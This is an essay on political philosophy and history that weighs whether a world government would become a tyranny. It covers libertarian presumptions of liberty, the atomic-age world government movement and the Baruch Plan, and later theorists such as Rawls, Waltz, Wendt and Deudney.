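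De Jasay thought it nonsensical to demand proof that an act is harmless. His defenders have used this argument against the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids any act until someone proves it safe. Sheldon Richman, in FEE's *Liberty and Political Obedience* (2007), says that the principle defeats itself, because its supporters would first have to prove that adopting it would do no harm. The argument also counts against opponents of world government who ask its advocates to prove that it would *never* become a tyranny. These opponents can fairly ask for a specific reason why people everywhere must obey a new authority, and they can offer evidence that a tyranny is probable enough to worry about.

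De Jasay had to say which acts the presumption covers, since nobody thinks it covers murder. In a later column for Econlib, he explained that the rules of justice first forbid some acts, and the presumption applies to the rest. The chapter *Moralizing Liberty* makes a similar distinction explicit, between liberty, which is freedom to do what is morally permissible, and licence. It argues that only this moralised kind of liberty can support a presumption.

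The difficulty is that people must then agree about justice before they can say whose liberty is at risk. Suppose a world government confiscated every nuclear weapon. If states and their citizens may permissibly keep such weapons, the confiscation restricts liberty and needs a justification. If keeping them is an unjust threat to everyone else, the confiscation takes away only licence, and the presumption does not apply.

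### Barnett's constitutional version

Randy Barnett, an American legal scholar, turned the presumption into a rule for judges in *Restoring the Lost Constitution* (2004). American courts normally presume that a law is constitutional, so a citizen who challenges it has to show that it isn't. Under Barnett's rule, the federal or state government would instead have to show that any law restricting liberty was both necessary and proper, and the court would otherwise strike it down.

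Barnett relied partly on the Ninth Amendment, under which the Constitution's list of rights must not be taken to deny others "retained by the people". He reasoned that rights people retain must have existed before the government, so the government has to justify limiting them. If citizens had to prove their case each time, their rights would be only permissions. The Atlas Society's *The Normality of Freedom* criticises him for taking the existence of such rights for granted and ignoring the point about proof that de Jasay had made central.

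Joel Alicea raised a different objection, which First Things' *Contra Randy Barnett and the Presumption of Unconstitutionality* (2013) reports with approval. A court may strike down a law that conflicts with the Constitution. Under Barnett's rule it would also strike down a law that nobody had shown to do so, if the government failed to prove the law necessary. Alicea asks where judges get the authority to do that. Barnett must answer that the Constitution itself contains the presumption, which is the point in dispute.

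A world federation could adopt Barnett's rule, under which a world court would void any law the federation could not justify. The presumption would then be a safeguard within a world government rather than a reason to oppose one. The American record suggests that such a safeguard may be weak. FEE notes that the courts have not used the Ninth Amendment to protect unlisted rights, and that the conservative jurist Robert Bork compared it to a text hidden under an ink blot. A world court would also be part of the government it was restraining, and if it failed, there would be no foreign courts or governments to turn to.

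### Huemer's vigilante and the problem of property

Michael Huemer, an American philosopher, begins *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) with a village that has a crime problem. A resident takes up a gun, catches some of the criminals and locks them in his basement. He then goes door to door asking his neighbours to pay him. In the European Liberal Forum's retelling, *Does the state have the right to coerce* (2022), he imprisons anyone who refuses, alongside the looters. Most readers think he has no right to the money. But governments also punish criminals, demand payment and lock up people who won't pay.

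Huemer considers two possible explanations for why we judge the cases differently. The first is that governments do different things from the vigilante, but when he changes the story to make their conduct more alike, the vigilante still seems to be in the wrong. That leaves the second, that governments are a special kind of agent with a right to coerce that nobody else has. Huemer examines the usual grounds for such a right, including a social contract, democratic consent and the good results of government, and rejects them all.

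He concludes that if a private person would be wrong to use force for some purpose, a government would be wrong too. In Cato Unbound's *The Problem of Authority* (2013) he stresses that this does not immediately mean we must abolish the state. Econlib (2013) quotes his view that this principle condemns most of what governments do and leaves only the actions that libertarians accept.

Huemer still allows some coercion in emergencies. He describes a lifeboat that will sink unless the passengers bail out the water. If they refuse, one of them may force the others to bail, but may not take their valuables or force them to do something useless. The person using force must also have good grounds to think that bailing will work. By analogy, a real threat to humanity's survival might justify a world authority that used force only to counter that threat. In a later essay, "The Case for Tyranny", Huemer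 considered the possibility that such threats might justify much more.

A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* answers that the argument also counts against property rights. Property owners, too, say that everyone else has a duty to respect their claims, and that they may use force, or hire someone else to use it, against people who don't. If no government has this kind of authority, the contributor argues, then neither do property owners, whose rights Huemer's preferred society would rely on. On this view, anyone confident that people can own things has reason to suspect a mistake in the case against the state.

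The objection also applies to libertarians other than Huemer. A fence stops people from walking where they could otherwise walk, and police will remove a trespasser by force. So if every restriction needs a justification, property does too, and a libertarian can't treat existing holdings as a state of freedom that only governments disturb. Econlib's *Treasure Island* replies that ownership is a fact of life with origins too old to trace, so the burden of proof lies with whoever says that owners need a special right. But many states' hold on their territory also has origins too old to trace. If long possession needs no defence, neither does their rule, though de Jasay certainly did not believe this about states.

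### Why not make peace or justice the default?

In *The Place of Liberty in David Hume's Project* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Capaldi writes that there is "no philosophical argument for liberty: it is the default position". *Finding Fault with the Default Theory*, a response in Liberty Matters, replies that Capaldi admits there is no uncontroversial definition of liberty, so a government accused of restricting it can deny the charge, and the accuser can reply only by insisting on one definition. The response also argues that even if everybody agreed on the definition, someone could still propose peace, stability or justice as the default. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the 1640s and 1650s, put peace first and treated liberty as whatever the law did not regulate.

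If peace were the default, the defenders of separate states would bear the burden of proof, as they did under Cloots's question, and the advocates of a world government would prevail if the arguments were evenly balanced. Hobbes did not go this far. Writing long before nuclear weapons, he thought disorder among states was less miserable than disorder among individuals, because rulers who faced one another like gladiators still protected their subjects' work.

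Another contributor to the same debate, in Liberty Matters (2018), thinks Hume believed that societies achieve liberty late in their development. On this view, people need a settled authority before they can enjoy much freedom. If the same is true of the world, an authority over states might have to come before secure liberty for their citizens. This would be dangerous, because liberty might not follow.

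John Rawls accepted a presumption in favour of liberty. For income and wealth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he started from equality and allowed only those inequalities that most help the worst off. Someone who holds both views will find that they conflict globally, because a government strong enough to reduce inequality between countries would also be strong enough to threaten freedom.

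A defender of the presumption writing for Liberty Fund concedes much of this, admitting that the principle can be overridden, does not cover some matters, is ambiguous on others, and has no ultimate foundation, but doubts that these are reasons to discard it. This modest position seems to me too weak to serve as a proof, but about strong enough to place the burden of argument on those who would restrict liberty.

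### From persons to governments

All these defences protect individuals, not states. A state's freedom from outside control may only leave its ruler free to oppress, so a presumption against coercing people does not automatically favour two hundred governments over one. De Jasay concluded that the legitimacy of "any type of government" is morally indefensible if governing requires a general duty to obey, which condemns existing states as well as a future world government. DBx adds, in his comment on Brennan, that laws about how a government is organised need not be presumed illegitimate, and laws setting the number of governments might be of this kind.

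One could close the gap by claiming that a world government would increase the total amount of coercion. But it might also remove much of the coercion that states now impose, since they conscript soldiers and raise taxes for their armies partly because they fear one another. Mill offered a historical parallel. For more than a thousand years, the Church failed to stop European nobles from fighting one another and tyrannising their serfs, and the fighting ended only when kings became strong enough to stop it. But the kings kept fighting each other, and many ruled as absolute monarchs.

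There is no unit for measuring coercion, so it is unclear how many abolished border controls would make up for a worldwide ban on some line of research. A libertarian may refuse to add restrictions up and insist that each needs its own justification, but then each existing restriction needs one too. The claim about total coercion can therefore count against a particular design for a world government, but it doesn't create a general presumption against having one.

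Human fallibility better connects the presumption in favour of liberty to the danger of a world government. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who silence an opinion assume that they cannot be wrong, and that different "experiments in living" show which ways of life succeed. Meany adds that officials who demand evidence before they allow an experiment prevent the evidence from existing. Separate governments can experiment with their laws in the same way. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, and people elsewhere could then see what happened. If a world government had forbidden women to vote everywhere, there would have been no such example to show that the ban was a mistake.

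The same example shows how little variety separate states can produce. Mill complained in 1869 that no society had ever tried anything except the rule of men, although there had been thousands of independent governments. Experiments are useful only if their failures stay local. A country that tries a bad school system harms its own children, but one that mishandles a nuclear crisis may kill people everywhere. Fallibility is therefore a reason to leave most matters to separate governments, which a world federation with a short list of powers could do. It is a much stronger objection to a unitary world state than to such a federation.

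Irreversibility is the remaining link between the presumption in favour of liberty and the danger of a repressive world government. The harder it would be to remove a bad world government, the more confident people need to be that it would be good before they create it. Suppose, for illustration, that a good one would bring one unit of benefit a year for a century, and a bad one would do one unit of harm a year. If people could dismantle a bad one after a year, creating a world government would be worthwhile on average once the chance of a good one exceeded about 1 percent. If they were stuck with it for the whole century, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

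Mill gave a reason to expect that a repressive world government would be hard to undo. He wrote that people who gain legal power through physical force have very rarely lost that power until the physical force passed to the other side. The subjects of a world government that controlled all the armies would have to acquire that force without any foreign ally. But Mill also observed that absolute monarchy had lasted in most of Europe despite the visible example of freer and more prosperous countries. Foreign examples may weaken a bad government slowly, so the difference between one world government and many states is a matter of degree, and we need evidence to judge its size.

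Irreversibility makes the burden of justification heavier, although this concern doesn't follow from the presumption of liberty and would count equally against any other permanent mistake, including a refusal to form a world government that ended in human extinction. Meany holds that "the more severe the interference, the stronger the justification necessary", and coercion that people can neither escape nor reverse is more severe than the same coercion in a single country. This is the most plausible way to derive a special burden on world government from individual liberty, and it depends on premise 3.

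### What could rebut the presumption

The versions of the presumption differ in what they accept as a rebuttal and in how much proof they require.

| Version | What rebuts the presumption | How strong the proof must be |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | The general good requires the restraint | Positive reasons; the removal of all doubt if the rule also treats people unequally |
| Feinberg | The restraint prevents wrongful harm or serious offence, and no equally good alternative costs less | Lower when the possible harm is graver |
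| Gaus | Everyone subject to the rule has sufficient reason to prefer it to no rule | Sufficient for each person, judged by that person's own values |
| De Jasay | A specific objection to a specific act | Verified evidence, which may concern a probability of harm |
| Barnett | The law is necessary and proper | Enough to satisfy a court, for each law |
| Huemer | A private person could use the same force for the same purpose | Good grounds for thinking that the force is needed and will work |

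Richman would go further than de Jasay's own wording. In FEE's article he asks for the criminal standard, proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

Gaus's version may be the hardest for a world government to meet. A religious community that has good reason, by its own beliefs, to prefer the present disorder to any common authority could block a world government, even if billions of other people wanted one. Under de Jasay's version, evidence of danger could justify stopping a particular act, such as building a weapon, but no amount of evidence would give a world government standing authority, because he rejected any general duty to obey.

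Mill, Feinberg and Huemer are more open to coercion. Each would count preventing a catastrophe as a reason for it, and Feinberg would accept a fairly low probability if the catastrophe were grave enough. Advocates of a world government would still have to show that coercion would work and that treaties would not be enough. Even then, its powers would be limited. In Huemer's example, a passenger in a sinking lifeboat may force the others to bail out water, but may not force them to do anything else. A world government justified in the same way could claim only the powers needed to prevent the catastrophe.

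## World government after the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1957

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people came to believe that all states, like the passengers in Huemer's sinking lifeboat, faced a shared disaster that only a world government could prevent.

World government had supporters before the atomic bomb. In *Union Now* (1939), the American journalist Clarence Streit had proposed a union of fifteen democracies, presenting world government as a way to secure individual freedom. But the bomb brought the idea into ordinary politics. It fell after governments signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945 and before the Charter came into force that October, and to some people the new organisation already looked out of date. They included atomic physicists and Supreme Court justices, according to *Problem of World Government*, a comment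 in a law journal. In October 1945 Albert Einstein, Senator J. William Fulbright, Justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann called for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* in Teaching Social Studies. By 1949 six American states had applied for a convention to amend the U.S. Constitution so that the country could join a world federal government.

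### Reves, Einstein and Russell on tyranny

The movement's most popular book, Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*, came out shortly before Hiroshima. It argued that war has a single cause, contact between sovereign groups with no law above them. The Spectator (1947) likewise argued that a state keeps the peace among its people by subjecting them to law, but that seventy-odd states that answer to no law will be as violent as seventy lawless individuals.

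Emery Reves, a Hungarian-born publicist, answered the fear of a "super-state" by arguing that people already lived under one, because a nation-state could tax them, conscript them and send them to die. He called the nation-state "the modern Bastille", whatever the politics of its government. In *World Law and World Reform*, the philosopher Susanne Langer described how military preparation leads governments to require licences for harmless projects and turns law into a means of finding, controlling and using every person, even in countries where it once protected individual rights.

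Fear of other states explains conscription and official secrecy fairly well, but one-party rule less well, since a ruler who bans the opposition to stay in office would want to do so even if no foreign army existed.

Einstein recommended Reves's book in a November 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* article, which Time's *Einstein on Politics* says the broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, the version the *New Zealand Herald* printed, Einstein held that war was certain as long as powerful states remained sovereign, and that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to hand all their military strength to a world government. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, to ease Soviet distrust, and smaller nations could stay out.

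He feared that such a government would become a tyranny, but he feared "still more the coming of another war." He thought that every government is evil to some extent, but that war is a far greater evil. He also expected that if states did not create a world government by agreement, a more dangerous one would arise when the winner of the next war dominated everyone else.

The second reason is important to Einstein's argument because, if it is right, the choice is between two world governments, and the one that states have agreed to is probably less tyrannical. Anyone who rejects it has to compare a possible tyranny with a possible war. Einstein gave little help with that comparison, since he treated the war as certain and never estimated how likely the tyranny was.

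His world government would also have had a rather vague power to intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority and caused the kind of instability that leads to war. He gave Argentina and Spain as examples. He admitted that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but he exempted it because he did not think its internal conditions threatened peace.

In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) now preferred to limit a world authority to security, though he doubted that it could stay out of economic affairs altogether. Each country's people would elect their representatives by secret ballot, and the authority would keep no military secrets. He was willing to start the authority without the Soviet Union, which could stay out without penalty and join later.

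However, a country that joined could not leave, and Einstein accepted that this might lead to civil war. He also wanted to merge the national armies and station soldiers away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done, so that local loyalties would not sway them. This might well hold a federation together, but it would also suit a repressive government, because soldiers with no ties to a population may be more willing to fire on it.

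In *The Bomb and Civilization*, published twelve days after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) was more willing than Einstein to accept a world government created by force. He wanted an international authority with a monopoly of atomic bombs but doubted that the Americans or the Russians would agree to one. He ended by hoping that after the next world war one power would be strong enough "to establish a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe", which is close to the outcome Einstein considered dangerous.

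Russell had once been less sure that such a peace would be worth having. In *Icarus*, a short book of 1924, he called domination by one group, perhaps the United States, the only solid hope for an orderly world. But he wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable, given how sterile the Roman Empire had been. By 1945, when the atomic bomb had made such a collapse possible, he preferred domination by one group.

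### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States government proposed a world authority over atomic energy, though it never proposed a world government. The plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report of that March, which was largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

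Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with control over atomic energy from the mine onwards:

- It would bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, and own what those plants produced.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
- It would license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors and the production of radioactive tracers, and its staff would have a right of entry to every country.

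Baruch wanted the Authority to run dangerous plants because inspection alone was too weak. If only the Authority may run uranium plants, inspectors who find any other plant know it is a violation without having to work out what it is for. The Spectator (1946) added that inspectors would not always know what to look for. Baruch gave the same reason for letting the Authority study explosives, since it could not recognise secret weapons work unless it knew more about the subject than anyone else.

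A treaty would set the penalties for five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Baruch suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals as well as states, on the principles the Allies were then applying to Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

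Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment, but Baruch insisted that nobody should have a veto in atomic matters. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Several delegates privately called the no-veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. They had a point, because Baruch did not say whose forces would carry out a punishment. The great powers could probably have coerced a small state, but coercing the United States or the Soviet Union would have meant a major war, whatever the voting rules.

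The Soviet Union objected to the order of steps in Baruch's plan as well as to the loss of its veto. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their stock only when the system of control was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse, beginning with an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported the proposal to Washington. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) explains that the Authority would have decided by majority vote, independently of the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority.

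Historians and contemporaries have suggested other motives. Einstein thought the Soviet leaders feared that any supranational authority would threaten their social system, and so their own power. He also blamed the Americans, who had refused to renounce first use of the bomb until other countries accepted their terms. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov, who were building their own bomb, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

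On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the talks ended without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The plan threatened individual liberty less than most proposals for a world government did. Outside its own field, the Authority was to interfere as little as possible with private and national arrangements. But it would have known more about nuclear weapons than any government, and nobody else could lawfully have caught up. Baruch proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, which would have given some protection, since states could have seized the plants on their own soil if the Authority had begun to abuse its position. An aggressor could have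 seized them just as easily, which the penalties were supposed to prevent. Advocates of international control over AI have since taken the plan as a model.

### The Chicago draft constitution

In November 1945 Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, and Giuseppe Borgese, an Italian scholar in exile from Fascism, formed a committee to write a world constitution. Time reported that the aviator Charles Lindbergh telephoned Hutchins to ask what this world government was, and that Hutchins told him to call back in about two years.

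Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues took the danger of despotism seriously in *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948). Their Federal Republic of the World would have had only the powers the constitution gave it, and the member states would have kept the rest. Every three years, voters would elect one delegate per million people to a Federal Convention, which would choose a legislative council of 99 members and, every six years, a president. The president could serve only one term, and the next president had to come from a different region of the world.

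An unusual office, the Tribune of the People, would have spoken for minorities and defended people's rights against the world government and its member states. The Tribune could have required the Supreme Court to review a decision. The office would have gone to the runner-up in the Convention's vote, so that the majority could not install its favourite.

Hutchins and colleagues gave control of the army to seven Guardians, the president and six council members. Serving officers could not be Guardians, and no region could supply more than two of the seven.

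They also banned discrimination, slavery, arbitrary searches and unfair trials outright. The freedoms of speech, the press, assembly and travel had weaker protection, because the government could suspend them in an emergency. The Guardians had to propose the emergency, and two-thirds of both the council (66 votes) and the highest court, the Grand Tribunal, had to agree. Ending an emergency early against the Guardians' wishes was harder, since it took three-quarters of both bodies, or 75 votes on the council. However, each emergency expired after six months unless the same two-thirds renewed it, so 34 councillors could stop it from becoming permanent.

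The presidency was the weakest part of the design. The president would run the executive, propose laws, chair the Guardians and serve as chief justice. Kant would have recognised the danger of combining so many powers, although the draft barred presidents from judging their own disputes with the council. The president would also appoint the Grand Tribunal's sixty justices, twelve every third year, and so would normally choose 24 in a term. Yet the Grand Tribunal had to agree to any impeachment or state of emergency.

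Two other provisions would have worried anyone who relied on exit or resistance. The republic was to be "indivisible", so no state could secede. If a majority of the Guardians expected a region to rebel, any Guardian from that region would lose office unless the others unanimously decided otherwise. The region would then have lost its say in commanding the army when the army was most likely to be used against it.

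### Hayek's federation

The Chicago draft included the kind of economic powers that the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek had attacked in *The Road to Serfdom*, his 1944 book against central planning. Hutchins and colleagues wanted a world bank, federal ownership of transnational monopolies, and a Planning Agency to judge the "social usefulness" of plans to develop resources and inventions, whether public or private.

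Hayek thought planners have to decide whose needs matter most and override everyone who disagrees. In the last chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, he argued that this would be worse internationally, because different peoples share fewer ideas about what is fair. He doubted that Norwegian fishermen would give up their own prospects to help Portuguese ones. An international planning body would therefore have to impose its priorities by force, and in practice the strongest nations would choose them.

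But Hayek still wanted states to give up some sovereignty. He called for an international authority that could stop states from harming one another but not tell them what to do. Its powers would be mainly negative and about as limited as those of a laissez-faire state. He thought it should be a federation, because the central authority would restrain the member states and be restrained in turn by the powers they reserved. He did not expect it to cover the world at first, and suggested starting with Western Europe, the British Empire and perhaps the United States.

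A ban on making bombs would fit this scheme. The ownership of mines and reactors that Baruch proposed would fit less well, and the Chicago Planning Agency would not fit at all. Even negative powers can be broad, because an authority that may forbid whatever harms other countries must decide what counts as harm. A tariff, a subsidy or a safety rule can hurt a foreign producer.

Other classical liberals disagreed about how far political union should go. Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's mentor, had written in *Liberalism* in 1927 that liberals should extend political organisation until it reached a world state uniting all nations as equals. Hayek became more cautious, and in *The Constitution of Liberty* in 1960 he held that until individual freedom was much more secure, a world state would probably endanger civilisation more than even war. Einstein had weighed the same two dangers and reached the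 opposite conclusion. Hayek's two positions are compatible if a limited federation of like-minded countries is safe and a state covering everyone is not, but they show that a commitment to liberty does not settle the question.

### Niebuhr and Arendt

When a fellow member of the Chicago committee asked Borgese whether world government was possible, he replied, "It is necessary; therefore, it is possible" (The Great Ideas, *The Making of World Government*, 2023). The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr spent much of the 1940s attacking this kind of inference.

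Niebuhr (1942) complained that idealists imagined a central pool of power without asking what would fill it. In a 1946 essay for *The Nation*, quoted in Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he traced the mistake to social contract theory. He argued that Americans thought people could create a government by signing a document. But every human community had a long history of cohesion before anyone deliberately tried to alter it, and the world as a whole had no such history. He also noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian.

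Other Protestant writers shared his doubts. Richard Fagley's *World Government vs. World Community* cited a church conference at Oxford that had called for limits on national sovereignty but held that law must rest on common moral convictions. In The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion*, an American contributor wrote during the war that a world community "must grow" and "cannot be manufactured", and wanted the wartime alliance to be its nucleus.

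Supporters of world government could answer that the bomb had given humanity a shared fear. Niebuhr replied in a 1949 essay for *Foreign Affairs* that fear of a common enemy had often united peoples, but fear of each other had never led them to form a community.

Niebuhr's argument is mainly about feasibility, but it also bears on tyranny. People usually accept losing an election if they regard the winners as members of the same community. If they don't, the government has to rely on force, and a world government without a world community would need a great deal of it. But the argument makes community sound more fixed than it is. Governments have often helped to create one through schools, courts and elections, and India has remained a single state since 1947 without a common language. Niebuhr did not rule out a world community for ever. He called it humanity's "final possibility and impossibility"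 in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt had personal reasons to value a world of many states. She fled Nazi Germany in 1933, escaped from occupied France, and found refuge in the United States. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she warned that a highly organised humanity might one day decide democratically that it would be better off killing some of its members. Even a democratic world government could therefore commit genocide, and its victims would have no other country to flee to.

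Lee's *The Real Promise of Federalism* traces Hannah Arendt's view through her later writings. In an essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers, first published in 1957, Arendt objected that a sovereign world state would be "unchecked and uncontrolled by other sovereign powers". In a 1970 interview she said that it could easily become "the most frightful tyranny conceivable", because nobody could escape its police "until it finally fell apart". Like Kant, she expected the tyranny to end, so her argument offers little support for the fear that it would be permanent.

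Arendt did not defend national sovereignty either. She thought that freedom depends on different people deliberating as equals, and that any sovereign will, national or global, suppresses this. She favoured a worldwide federal structure in which the members check one another, with the highest authority between states rather than above them. Lee points out that she never settled who the members would be. If states do the deliberating, they may pursue interests that their citizens do not share. It is also hard to see how such an authority could have stopped a determined government from building a bomb in 1946, which was the problem Baruch and Einstein were trying to solve.

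### What followed without a world government

States eventually chose a much weaker form of control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material and promotes peaceful uses, but it does not own the world's uranium or run the world's reactors. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945.

Einstein's claim that another great war was certain now looks too strong, although the danger may still have been large. By late 2026, 77 years had passed since the first Soviet atomic test without a nuclear war. If the annual chance of one had been 5 percent, the chance of avoiding it for the whole period would have been about 2 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been about 46 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 percent, which would still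 make a nuclear war likely over two centuries.

A world government would not necessarily have been the safer choice. Einstein accepted that his version might lead to civil war, and Russell's hope depended on another world war coming first. The years since 1945 also provide no direct evidence of how a world government would have treated its subjects, because nobody has lived under one.

The proposals of the time show that a world government formed by agreement would have had to include the Soviet Union. Einstein wrote in 1945 that the three great powers need not change their internal structure to join. Stalin's government, which already held more than a million people in labour camps, would have been one of the three founders, with an equal share in writing the constitution.

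## Whether a world state could stay democratic, 1971 to 2026

Reinhold Niebuhr eventually changed his mind about world government. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig 2008), he and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau had concluded by about 1960 that nuclear weapons made a world government logically necessary, although neither could say how the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to it. The philosophers and political scientists who took up the subject after 1970 mostly had a democratic one in mind, and they disagreed about whether it would stay democratic.

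### Rawls's forecast and Waltz's reason

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls worked out principles for a single society, which he treated as closed to the rest of the world. He turned to relations between societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he dismissed world government in one sentence, which Mises Review quotes with approval. Following Kant, he predicted that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, with civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their autonomy.

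In *The Universal Republic*, the political scientist Koenig-Archibugi (2024) complains that Rawls and other leading theorists rejected the idea of a world state simply by citing what Kant had written two centuries earlier. The complaint is fair, because Rawls used none of the evidence that had accumulated since Kant wrote. Kant himself had almost no record of large republics to go on, since the American federal constitution had been in force for only six years when he published his warning.

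Rawls's two outcomes also have opposite causes, since despotism requires a central government strong enough to crush the regions and constant civil strife requires one too weak to do so. He does not explain why a world government could not fall between the two, as the federal governments of Canada and Australia do.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz warned that states would treat any serious move towards a world government as "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He argued that states will not hand over their security to a central agency unless it can protect them from one another. The stronger the states are, the stronger the agency has to be and the more each state stands to lose if a rival controls it, so they would fight over it.

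Both sides in the Cold War feared this. Yunker (2015), in *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, thinks Waltz worried that the Soviet Union would take over a world government and impose communism through it. Yunker also quotes a Soviet lawyer, E. A. Korovin, who suspected that supporters of a world parliament wanted a majority that could dictate to everyone else. Yunker concludes that the collapse of Soviet communism removed the main reason for Waltz's warning.

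But Waltz's reasoning does not depend on communism. People compete to control every government, usually peacefully when they have little to lose from an election defeat. A world federation could lower the stakes by having few powers. It would still need the power to disarm the United States, China and Russia if it was to prevent a nuclear war, and that power alone would be worth fighting for.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

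Alexander Wendt, another American theorist of international relations, thinks conflict will push states to unite. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guesses that a world state, his term for a world government, will emerge within one or two centuries.

His argument starts from a desire for recognition, an idea he takes from the German philosopher Hegel. To recognise people is to accept that they have a legitimate standing that limits what may be done to them. A slave lacks it, and so does an enemy whom anyone may kill. Groups want recognition as well as individuals, and where no higher authority exists they can fight for it. Meanwhile, states that fear one another compete to build better weapons, so fighting becomes more destructive and refusing recognition becomes more expensive. Wendt describes five stages:

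1. In a *system of states*, no state recognises any other, and the strong may conquer the weak.
2. In a *society of states*, governments recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, in which their citizens die.
3. In a *world society*, states settle their disputes without violence, but nobody has to help the victim if one of them attacks.
4. Under *collective security*, states defend one another, but any of them may leave and rearm.
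5. In a *world state*, a common authority enforces everyone's standing.

States can skip stages or fall back, but Wendt believes only the last stage is stable. The step from collective security to a world state is the hardest to justify, because states that already defend one another seem to have what they need. Wendt answers that recognition isn't genuine if the other side can withdraw it at will. He admits the great powers are the largest obstacle, since they can safely ignore everyone else. He expects them to give way as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and to groups such as al-Qaeda.

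Few scholars have defended Wendt's claim of inevitability. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that very little, except perhaps death, is beyond the power of human will. But even if Wendt is wrong about inevitability, he could be right that a despotic world government would not last.

### Would a despotic world state be unstable?

Wendt grants that a world state could be despotic if it had only a monopoly of force that people accepted as legitimate. He calls such a state an empire and thinks it would eventually break up, because the people it failed to recognise would keep struggling. He thinks a world state that recognised everyone as equal would be stable and unlikely to be despotic.

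The word "eventually" is the weak point in Wendt's reply. He concedes that unequal political orders have survived for long periods, and he explains why. People may put their safety before their standing or may have learned to think that they deserve no better, and those who want to rebel have trouble acting together. The Roman Empire kept slaves for as long as it existed. A world tyranny that lasted three hundred years would count as unstable in Wendt's sense, even though ten or more generations would have been born under it. His reply is therefore a reason to doubt permanent lock-in, but it does not refute most of premise 3.

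His best historical evidence is the end of the colonial empires. In 1945 most of the world's people lived in empires that did not treat them as full subjects, and within a few decades nearly all of them had won independence. But many had outside help. Japan had driven the European powers out of much of South-East Asia during the war, and the Algerian rebels who fought France in the 1950s had bases in Tunisia and Morocco. Opponents of a world government would have no outside state to help them. Wendt himself says that a world state's ability to prevent secession would make it more stable than any system of separate states, but a despot could use the same ability.

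Wendt does not promise democracy either. He accepts that a world state would be very distant from its citizens, but points out that large democracies already have this problem. He adds that democracy is only one source of legitimacy, and that prosperity, efficiency and the enforcement of equal standing may matter as much or more. The people of his stable world state might therefore be unable to vote their government out of office. Kant would have called such a state a despotism if the same ruler made and executed its laws.

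Wendt is more persuasive when he turns the charge of despotism against separate states. A sovereign state can use violence against foreigners who have no say in its decisions, and he cites the civilians whom American forces killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Any comparison of a world government with the present system has to include these deaths. A world government would at least be accountable to its victims under its own laws, although that would help them only if its courts were independent.

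### Deudney's third option, and looser federations

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, tries to avoid the choice between separate states and a powerful centre. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that anarchy and hierarchy are dangerous for the same reason, which is that nothing restrains a violent neighbour under anarchy or a violent ruler under hierarchy. He finds a third arrangement, "negarchy", in the republican tradition, where the members of a union restrain one another and the centre.

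His main example is the United States before the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, citizens were armed, and the federal government had no monopoly of force. He proposes a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons. Territorial states would remain, and a system of mutual restraint modelled on arms control would contain their arsenals, so that no single authority would hold all the bombs.

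Craig reports another reason for Deudney's optimism, which resembles Langer's argument from the 1940s. Rulers use foreign enemies to justify repression, and a world government would have none. But rulers have also used separatists, terrorists and religious minorities as excuses. Some of the internal dangers would be real. Somebody might be secretly building a bomb, and looking for it could require searches almost anywhere.

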